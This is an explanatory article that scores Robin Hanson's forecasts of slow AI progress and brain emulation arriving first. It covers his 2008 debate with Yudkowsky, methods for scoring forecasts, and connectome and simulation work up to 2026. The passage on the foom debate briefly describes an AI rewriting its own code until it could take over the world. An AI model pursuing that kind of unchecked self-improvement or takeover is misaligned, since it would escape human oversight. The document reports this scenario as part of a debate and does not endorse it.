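# Robin Hanson's forecasts of slow AI progress and brain emulation first: how they have held up

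## What did Robin Hanson forecast about AI, and how can it be scored?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a co-founder of the blog Overcoming Bias. Since 2008 he has argued that machines as capable as people are probably a long way off, that computer copies of human brains will probably reach that level before software built from scratch does, and that automation will keep displacing workers slowly in the meantime. He first published these views years before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and restated several of them after those models appeared.

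In the early 1980s, Hanson read an article on artificial intelligence by the researcher Doug Lenat and quit a physics doctorate at the University of Chicago to work on AI at Lockheed, as he recalls in *This Time Isn’t Different*. He stayed in AI research until 1993, moving from Lockheed to NASA's Ames center, and later took a doctorate in social science and became an economist. His George Mason University faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*, credits him with pioneering work since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. He also thinks people should bet on what they believe. In a passage from his 1995 article "Could Gambling Save Science?", reprinted in *quotes betting*, he challenges anyone who thinks a market price is obviously wrong to "put your money where your mouth is".

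Hanson initially forecast fast AI progress. In 1983, he took new demonstrations as a sign that machines would soon out-think people. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he calls this "quite wrong" and adds that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

### The terms

A brain emulation, or "em" in Hanson's shorthand, is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson described how to make one in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. Technicians would scan a real brain finely enough to see the location and type of each part of each neuron. They would also need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Combining the scan and the models should give a program with the same input-output behavior as the original brain, without anyone having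 to understand how the mind as a whole works.

De novo AI is AI that people program or train rather than copy from a brain. In 2008 Hanson called this alternative to emulation "hand-coded AI", which fitted the software of the time. Large language models get their knowledge from huge amounts of human writing, not from hand-coding, but they are still de novo AI because they aren't copied from a brain.

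Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well, but sources define it differently. In his 2008 article, Hanson's standard was machines "able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans do". The editors who later asked him for a date used a stricter standard, a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, distinguishes human-level machine intelligence, which has to outperform people on all tasks, from transformative AI, which might only complement them on some. A system could meet one of these standards years before another, so a forecast date means little unless the standard is stated.

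Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. In Econlib's *Why I Win* (2016), a bettor explaining his success says that before a wager on unemployment, he looked at all the figures since 1948 and assumed that the future would resemble them. Hanson treats AI the same way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he counted earlier waves of excitement in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each based on impressive demonstrations, and asked whether the latest demonstrations stood out from the old ones. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was a real jump, but thought it no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

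An outside-view forecast depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster picks. In his 2008 article, Hanson also takes an outside view, but he uses economic history and reaches a much more dramatic forecast. Growth sped up by a factor of between 60 and 250 when farming replaced hunting, and again when industry replaced farming, so another such jump may lie ahead. One of his comparisons puts it at around 2075.

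Foom is a very fast rise in a single AI system's ability through self-improvement. Hanson argued against it in late 2008 in a long exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote for the same blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In Hanson's summary of the argument for foom, a machine that can rewrite its own code gets better at improving itself as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go in days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. He answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use better tools to make better tools, but his team never became radically productive. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. In 2019 he still gave foom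 some probability, but less than he thought others did.

### The forecasts

In 2008 Hanson guessed that copying the brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century, because of how much a mind contains. If trends continued, he wrote, good enough computers and brain scans would exist in a few decades, though the models of neuron parts might take longer. By the time he answered the editors' question, when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he had softened this view and thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

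In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson asked experienced researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years and concluded that, "at current rates of progress", human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he predicted it would take about a century if brain emulation succeeds and two to four centuries if it does not. In the GPT-3 period, he put his median at roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years and said he would be happy to bet on it.

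Hanson made two more forecasts in 2016. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, he doubted that deep learning, the newly fashionable method of training many-layered neural networks, could remake the world economy in two decades. He said that insofar as the boom rested on hopes that grand, it "must soon bust". He also bet the writer Calum Chace that no machine would have common sense by 23 July 2026. In *common-sense, Einstein*, Chace describes common sense as a mental model of the world good enough to predict what an action will lead to. The two men did not try to agree on an exact definition and left the decision to a judge, David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists.

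In his most recent forecast, the 2025 essay *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson expects AI to take decades to noticeably affect economic statistics such as GDP growth or workforce participation, the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one. "GPT" here stands for general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads to most of the economy, as steam and electricity did.

| Forecast | When made | Deadline | Would count for it | Would count against it |
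|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation reaches human level before de novo AI | 2008; weaker in the early 2020s | None | A working human emulation while de novo AI still falls short; emulation research closing the gap | De novo AI at human level first; de novo AI pulling far ahead |
| Human-level AI is a century or more away, perhaps several, at past rates | 2012, 2017, 2019 | None at first; later "not in the next thirty years", so the early 2050s | Progress in most fields of AI at the old pace | Human-level AI by the early 2050s; a clear and lasting acceleration |
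| The AI boom of the 2010s will bust | 2016 | "Soon"; the two decades end in 2036 | AI spending and revenue collapse after disappointing results | Large new revenue in many industries; many big occupations automated |
| No machine has common sense | 2016 | 23 July 2026 | No machine meets the description by that day | A machine meets it by that day |
| AI takes decades to show in growth or workforce statistics | 2025; a similar view of jobs in 2014 | None; two decades would end in 2045 | Growth and participation stay within their usual range | An early break in either one that economists can trace to AI |

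Hanson forecasts slow progress toward human-level AI but very large effects once it arrives. He expects that once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as a person, it will change the world more in five years than the previous three hundred years did, with the economy doubling every few months. His forecasts therefore don't support the view that AI will never matter much, and ordinary economic growth in 2026 is no evidence against his picture of what happens after human-level AI arrives.

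### Scoring

A forecast with a deadline can be settled by that date. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good example. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The stakes also imply a probability, since MacAskill's side profits on average only if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent.

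Of Hanson's forecasts in the table, only the common-sense bet specified both a day and a judge. For "bust" and "noticeable effects", the scorer has to choose a threshold, and that choice can decide the result. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion to data centers. By that standard, share prices could halve without a bust. For workforce effects, *zeshen's Shortform* reproduces the terms of a wager that AI will not have upended the US economy by February 2029. The skeptic can still win with unemployment at 18 percent. Unemployment far below that level would still be a "noticeable" effect, to use Hanson's word, so the skeptic could win this wager even if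 Hanson's forecast had failed.

Hanson's estimate of "at least a century at current rates" applies only if AI research continues at the same speed. If research speeds up tenfold, his arithmetic is still right, but we can no longer use it to predict when human-level AI will come. His median of 2150 and his thirty-year minimum have no such condition, so a speedup does not excuse errors in them. Anyone who turns a conditional estimate into a date is in effect also forecasting that the condition will last.

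Forecasts about what AI can do should also be scored separately from forecasts about its effects on the economy. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2010 that no machine would translate contracts as well as a professional before 2030, and that the number of translators would fall by less than a tenth by then. In 2024 a program matches the professionals in blind tests, but courts still accept only translations signed by a human, and by 2030 the profession has shrunk by 3 percent. The forecaster was wrong about ability and right about jobs. How much credit the jobs forecast deserves depends on the reasoning behind it. If the forecaster expected translators to keep their jobs because machines would translate badly, the forecast came true by luck.

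Economists expect the same gap between capability and economic effect on a much larger scale. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Hanson has not always separated capability from economic effect. In the AI Impacts interview, he suggested tracking the automation of US jobs as a possible measure of AI progress, and he has cited AI's very low share of what the world pays for work as a reason to think human-level AI is far off. If ability is measured by pay, a model that passes every exam but earns little shows little progress, though many of his critics would say such a model refutes his forecasts.

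Undated forecasts are harder to score because there is no set date on which they can be proved wrong, but evidence can still make them less likely. For example, someone in 2012 might have thought it equally likely that human-level AI was centuries away or only decades away. They might also have given machines able to write working software by 2026 a 1 in 10 chance on the "centuries" view and a 1 in 2 chance on the "decades" view. Once such machines exist, the odds move from even to 5 to 1 against "centuries", and its probability drops from 50 percent to about 17. The "centuries" view isn't refuted, since human-level AI could still take until 2300. Had years passed without such progress, the odds would have moved toward "centuries" instead.

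Hanson pointed out in 2019 that how much an early surprise should count depends on how smooth progress is. Suppose the mean wait for AI is two centuries. If AI might arrive in one leap, with the same chance each year, that chance is 1 in 200, and the chance of arrival within 14 years is about 7 percent. If progress comes in many small steps, as Hanson believes, the wait might be 10 percent shorter or longer than the mean, and arrival within 14 years is next to impossible. AI should then have covered only about 7 percent of the distance by year 14. Hanson's rejection of foom therefore makes his long timeline easier to test, because it commits him to slow progress along the way as well as a late arrival.

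A forecast's score should also depend on how confident it was. "A bit more likely" means a probability slightly above 50% that one of two routes comes first, so the forecaster should lose little if the other does. Chace reports Hanson's view of machine common sense by 2026 as "no chance at all", which should count heavily against him if it is wrong.

Comparing a forecast with other people's helps show how bad a miss is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that the general public, AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records had all expected slower progress than occurred. Since this was the usual error, the size of Hanson's error is what needs explaining. A 2017 panel in IEEE Spectrum allows a comparison with others who had thought about the question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil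 said 2029, and the psychologist Gary Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that read and reason as fluently as people. Only the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to take as long as Hanson did, at well over a hundred years, and he had changed the question to require consciousness as well.

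## Why did he expect brain emulation to arrive before other human-level AI?

Hanson expected emulation to come first because he thought people would learn to copy a mind long before they learned to design one. Copying a mind requires understanding the brain's small parts, while designing one requires supplying everything the mind knows and can do. Hanson's years in AI research had persuaded him that supplying all of this would be extremely slow.

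### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, made the case the year after he left AI research. ("Upload" is an older word for an em.) He began with a supposition: that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people face. In a footnote he called this his impression from nine years in the field and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

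1. Computers keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone understands intelligence. They will match the brain's computing power while programmers still can't make them think as well as people do.
2. Meanwhile, neuroscientists learn how small brain units such as synapses and cells respond to signals, without learning how the whole brain produces thought.
3. Technicians scan a real brain and combine the scan with models of these units to make an em.
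4. No other machine can replace human workers yet, so ems can earn wages and investors pay to create them.

Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. He thought software was holding AI back more than hardware was. Programmers in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. He even suspected that existing machines were fast enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone had known how to write one.

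In an interview from around 2018 (*Voices in AI*, Episode 60), Hanson said that emulation needs three technologies, none of which was good enough yet: plenty of cheap, fast, parallel computers; scans with enough chemical and spatial detail; and a model of how each kind of brain cell works. Engineers can improve computers and scanners without any theory of thought. In a 1994 calculation, he assumed that running an emulation at normal human speed would take 10^15 (a million billion) instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory.

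The cell models require some neuroscience, but only of small parts. Hanson argued in 1994 that good enough models must exist. He reasoned that ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite, so each unit can have only so many states and ways of interacting. He added that brains keep working through small disturbances, so a model need not be exact. He considered the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that quantum gravity plays an important role in the brain "extremely unlikely".

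In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson was optimistic even about the cell models, because researchers had already modeled some neuron parts adequately with modest effort and he saw no reason why the others should be harder. He also pointed to the Blue Brain project's model of a column of rat cortex, with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses, and to a Stockholm team's simulation of 8 million neurons. The larger simulation had roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Neither reproduced what a particular animal knew or did, as an emulation must.

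This route is attractive because the research needed depends on how many types of brain part there are, not on how much the person knows. Once the models of those parts work, a scan of a lawyer's brain copies her legal training along with everything else. The physicist Steve Hsu agreed with Hanson in *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) that emulation was the most plausible near-term route to AI, because nature had already done so much to optimize the brain. But Hsu thought it might take much longer than fifty years.

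Emulation has a commercial weakness, though, because a nearly correct brain model is useless. Hanson expected most models that got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go crazy or attempt suicide. In one of his 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he predicted that dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, because investors rarely put up with ten years of losses. De novo AI can earn money while still far below human level, and its developers can spend that money on more research, which favors it in a race with emulation.

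### Why AI built from scratch should take longer

Hanson thought a mind consists mostly of content. In the 2008 debate he defined a system's content as its small, modular features and its architecture as its most important, least modular ones. Content in his sense includes facts and anything else that helps a mind direct its attention well, such as a baby's inborn expectations about which patterns matter.

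In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works well because people got many details right over a long time, and that nobody could design a much better city from a single deep theory. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. He added that researchers still couldn't reproduce all the small, messy problem-solving that insects do, which suggested to him that hardware alone was not enough.

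This view explains his enthusiasm for Cyc, a store of common-sense facts that people enter mostly by hand. Its founder, Doug Lenat, wrote the article that first drew Hanson into AI. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that could improve its own methods, and concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that large software systems are limited because they break down on problems their builders did not foresee and take too much labor to build. They planned to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to read and learn for itself.

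A later article, also titled *CYC*, put the effort since 1984 at 100 person-years, most of it spent writing down knowledge about some 100,000 general concepts. The team had entered about a million facts and rules by hand, or about 10,000 per person per year and 40 per person per working day.

Hanson did not expect Cyc to reach human level soon. In 2008 he thought it held only a small fraction of human common sense, and he called a sudden "knowledge explosion" at Cyc possible but unlikely anytime soon. He favored the project because it was working on what he saw as the real bottleneck. He complained that academic researchers kept starting over with new architectures because they wanted to write papers, so their systems stayed "starved for content". He argued that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's. He predicted in a reply to readers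 that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc is more structured. Large language models instead learned directly from ordinary writing.

In December 2008, Hanson wrote that the idea of creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby isn't an example of that. Hanson answered that babies also inherit a lot of information in their genes, and that parents direct their children's attention and tell them things. An AI builder, he said, would likewise have to "find a way to inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

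Emulation is one way for a machine to inherit human content, since a scan captures all of an adult's content at once. Hanson's reply also allows that AI built from scratch could inherit this content by some other means, so his forecast of a long wait requires that nobody find a fast way to do it.

### His dates and odds

Hanson's best-known work on the subject, the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, adds little to the case for emulation coming first. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said the book describes the world "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI". In the 2018 interview, he said it is about what would follow from emulation, not how to achieve it. His forecast dates come mostly from his articles and interviews.

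| Year | Source | Date or odds for emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Hanson, *If Uploads Come First* | The scenario in which uploads come first is "rather likely"; no date |
| 2008 | IEEE Spectrum | The best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century; computers and scans ready in a few decades, cell models perhaps later |
| 2016 | MIT IDE | "Sometime in the next century", but not soon |
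| 2017 | IEEE Spectrum panel | Human-level AI in about a century if emulation succeeds |
| About 2018 | Voices in AI | "Roughly a century or so or sooner"; likely before ordinary software as good as humans |
| Early 2020s | Answer to editors | "A bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first |

A century from 2008 ends in 2108, and a century from 2018 ends in 2118, so ten years of research did not noticeably shorten his estimate of the time left until emulation. His 2008 forecast for computers and scans is easier to check, because "a few decades" from then ends around the 2030s or 2040s.

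Two other figures from 2016 are easy to mistake for odds on emulation. After debating Hanson that October, the economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30 percent. This figure assumes that ems already exist. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the chance of *The Age of Em* being a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. A book with hundreds of detailed predictions could easily be wrong somewhere even if ems arrive first.

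### Which premise decides the order?

Hanson assumes that the brain's parts are simple enough to model and that a scan can capture every detail that affects behavior. If either assumption is false, emulation may never work. He also assumes that a human-level mind needs an enormous amount of content, which AI builders can add only slowly. Cheap computing helps both emulation and other AI, so it has little effect on which comes first.

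Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first depends most on AI builders being slow to add content. In his talk *The Age of Em*, on the subject of the book, he called the steady accumulation of better software one of the most "straightforward, conservative" routes to human-level AI, but said it would take two to four centuries at the past pace. He expected emulation in about one century. On those numbers, emulation would still arrive first if brain research took nearly twice as long as he thought. But if other human-level AI took only fifty years, emulation would arrive second even if all his forecasts about neuroscience came true.

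An AI that needs a lot of content does not necessarily take long to build. Suppose human common sense amounts to 100 million entries like those in Cyc. At 10,000 entries per person per year, writing them would take 10,000 person-years, or a century for a team of 100 and one year for a team of 10,000. (Cyc's builders did not know how many entries they would need, and larger teams are harder to coordinate.) The wait therefore depends on how much people spend and whether they find a faster method than typing. In 1994 Hanson based his expectation that progress would stay slow on his own experience in the field. He later added estimates he collected from other AI researchers.

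In 2019 Hanson said his view of intelligence could change if he saw single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He said he would be especially influenced by evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. He read the research as showing that several modest improvements to the brain had given humans language and culture.

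### The objections of 2008

Yudkowsky thought that researchers could work out how intelligence operates, and he distrusted plans that avoided the problem. He argued that people who know only that birds somehow fly will struggle to build an aircraft, because they need the concept of lift. He still granted that copying the brain would work eventually, given enough time and resources. Hanson answered that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that anyone counting on future insights should ask how often such insights have come in the past. Yudkowsky replied that whether simple insights exist is a separate question from how soon people will find them. Hanson's answer mainly concerns timing, and a poor record over a few decades is weak evidence that no such insights exist.

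Yudkowsky also attacked Cyc directly, proposing to replace every English word in a supposed AI with a meaningless label and see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would retain almost no knowledge of the real world. Hanson objected that you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word you spoke or heard. That is a fair complaint about the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc understood its entries, since a person without words can still cook a meal or find the way home.

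Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how ems would become cheap. The first emulation might cost far more to run than a human worker earns, and Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude through trial and error. Yudkowsky doubted that they could do this without understanding the brain's software well enough to write their own AI. If he was right, cheap ems and AI written from scratch would arrive at about the same time. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include much more detail than they needed, so engineers could save money by leaving some out. This is plausible for the early savings, but engineers who find out which details a mind can do without are also learning how minds work.

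Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, accepted emulation first for the sake of argument and asked how long its lead would last. Fast ems could do a century of study in eight hours and then split into a million copies, so he asked whether they couldn't build a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson expected redesigning minds to remain very hard, though he thought a society as wealthy as the ems' might manage it. By 2016 he was suggesting that the age of ems might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

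Brain research could also help de novo AI before it produces any ems. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns, for example, AI researchers could build a machine that learns the same way without scanning anyone. Hanson could reply, based on his 1994 reasoning, that emulation requires understanding only small brain units, which reveals little about how the whole brain is organized. He could also reply that a machine with the right learning method would still start out empty and need a lifetime's worth of content. The second reply works only if supplying that content is slow. If the machine can absorb most of it from existing books and websites in a few months, even a small insight from neuroscience could be enough for de novo AI to arrive first.

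## Has brain emulation kept pace with AI built from scratch?

Brain emulation has advanced a long way since 2008, but AI built from scratch has advanced much further. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection in a fruit fly's brain. They have not yet produced a working emulation of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

In 2008, the year of Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a detailed roadmap for the field. An abstract of the roadmap describes emulation, unlike AI, as achievable by extrapolating from then-current technologies. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found large gains in recording, mapping and simulating brains, and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

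Much of this work concerns connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. The table shows how far researchers had got with five species by late 2026.

| Animal | Mapped | Made to run | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 300 neurons | About ten complete connectomes | A 136-neuron model that zigzags toward a chemical | The other neurons and most behaviors |
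| Larval zebrafish, about 140,000 neurons | A draft of the whole brain | Models of single circuits, such as one for eye position | Finished corrections; a model of the whole brain |
| Adult fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons in the brain | The whole brain and nerve cord | A simplified whole-brain model that reproduces parts of feeding and grooming | Learning, hormones, most behaviors |
| Mouse, about 70 million neurons | One cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | Models of single regions | Nearly all of the wiring |
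| Human, about 86 billion neurons | One cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain | A full-size run with guessed wiring | Nearly everything |

Progress has been very uneven across Hanson's three requirements: computers, scans and models of brain cells.

### Computers

Computers are the closest to being ready. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs). *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026), by the physician who led the work on the 2025 report, describes the shortcuts this took. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation took about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time, which is 1/120 of normal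 speed. It tested whether a computer could handle that many neurons, not whether they would do anything a person does.

Schons estimates that simulating as many neurons as a human brain has, using the simplest neuron models, would take about 20,000 current GPUs, and that moving data between the chips would still slow the simulation. This hardware would perform about 10^19 operations per second, roughly ten thousand times what Hanson assumed in 1994, with at least eight times the memory. A large data center has about this much computing power. Hanson's 2008 forecast of good enough computers within a few decades has therefore held up so far, though emulation may need much more detailed neuron models.

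### Scans

To make a connectome, technicians cut a dead brain into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading.

In 2008 only the worm *C. elegans* had a complete connectome. Researchers had spent 15 years on it, tracing neurons by hand and combining parts of five animals, and published it in 1986. The next complete connectome of an adult animal came in 2024, when Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues mapped a female fruit fly's 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The first version took 33 person-years of proofreading, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

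Newer fly maps include the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the legs. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) describes one such map, made by a team from Harvard, Princeton and elsewhere. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a September 2026 announcement from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, describes another, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images for it.

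*Fish Fire&Wire*, from the Janelia research campus in the United States, describes a draft wiring map for a vertebrate, covering about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish. The team had recorded the same fish's brain activity while it was alive and behaving, so they can compare its wiring with what its neurons did. They expect proofreading the map to take about 35 person-years.

Mammals are much harder. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons as an example of the impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came close to providing this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue, which held more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. They have proofread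 only some of the neurons. Five microscopes took about six months to image this cubic millimeter, so at that pace they would need about 250 years to image a whole mouse brain.

In 2008 the largest complete map had 300 neurons. Eighteen years later, the male fly connectome has about 550 times as many. At that rate of growth, maps would reach the size of a human brain, which has about 516,000 times as many neurons as the fly connectome, around 2064. Measured from the worm map of 1986, growth is slower and the date is around 2110. A trend drawn through two points is weak evidence, but both dates are compatible with Hanson's guess of about a century for emulation. They may be too early, because mammalian neurons are much bigger than a fly's. Schons reports that proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

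A human scan is also far too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish rate, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, which would come to $86 trillion for a human brain. To map a human brain for about a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the total cost to one cent per neuron, 10,000 times less than the zebrafish rate. The 165-fold drop from the worm to the zebrafish took about forty years.

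The cost of mapping brains may fall faster from now on. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Another technique swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, which makes its connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks mapping one could take about five years and cost $100 million in total, though no one has done it yet. Even if software took over nearly all proofreading, he would expect the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, or more than a dollar per neuron.

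Hanson also said scans would need enough chemical detail. Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape well but reveal little about its receptors or the channels that control its electrical behavior. Swollen tissue is better for studying these molecules because technicians can stain particular proteins in it.

### Models of brain cells

Cell models have fallen furthest behind Hanson's optimistic expectations of 2008. Work on the worm C. elegans suggests that they may be much harder to build than he thought. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, and a home computer can run 300 model neurons, but no model does everything the worm does.

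Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl, but its signals pass only from the neurons to the body. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, signals pass both ways. Its builders checked five of its 136 neurons against electrical measurements of real cells, estimated the others from similar cells, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms.

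All the worm simulations have a serious gap because they leave out neuropeptides, signaling molecules that can reach neurons without a direct connection. In one experiment, researchers switched on individual worm neurons and watched how others responded, across more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took routes other than those expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

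As Mineault explains, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. To measure these, researchers generally have to record living neurons. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm for a few minutes, or about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times per second. Scanning a dead brain can take years, but recording has to happen while the brain is working. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times per second would produce 17.2 trillion readings per second, about 860,000 times as many as in the mouse.

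Schons expects that for large brains, researchers will instead have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. This approach is close to Hanson's original plan, and Schons considers it promising but speculative.

He also thinks critics of emulation read too much into the lack of a working worm emulation. A crawling worm moves its head sideways by nearly twice its width every second, so its neurons are unusually hard to record. They could still be easy to model once someone has good measurements. This is a fair defense of Hanson's claim that cells are simple enough to model, but not of his timing, because researchers still have to get the measurements.

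Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the fly connectome into a running model with very simple methods. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they stimulated the sugar-tasting neurons, the model reproduced activity involved in feeding, and this matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This result gives some support to Hanson's argument that a brain model need not be exact. But the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent, and the model cannot learn.

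Flies may also be an easy case. Mineault notes that wiring drives much of a fly's behavior, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A useful em has to keep what a person has learned, so a method that works for a fly's built-in reactions could fail to copy a lawyer's training.

### The fly "upload" of March 2026

In early March 2026, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, an emulation research group, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the claim.

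Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what the company had built. Its engineers combined Shiu's brain model with an existing virtual fly body and a model of part of the fly's visual system. The program repeats the same steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar, activate matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
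3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into simple instructions, such as "turn" or "walk forward".
4. Separate controllers move the legs, and the fly's new position changes what it senses next.

The engineers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies walking, so the legs could move realistically without the brain model. They also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons, and the program uses only a handful. The visual model had little effect on what the simulated fly did. The company acknowledges these limits and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

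According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, critics asked how the brain model could control a body without a modeled spinal cord. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to the claim with *The digital sphinx*, in which she and her colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk by rewarding good movements. It learned to walk, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, conceded that Eon's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

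Brunton's experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation unless the same setup fails when someone replaces the wiring with a random network. It does not show that the fly connectome is useless, since Shiu's original feeding result did not depend on a trained body. When the September map appeared, hobbyists made virtual flies play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not use the connectome to get from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained on a single song and could not play others.

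### How far ahead is AI built from scratch?

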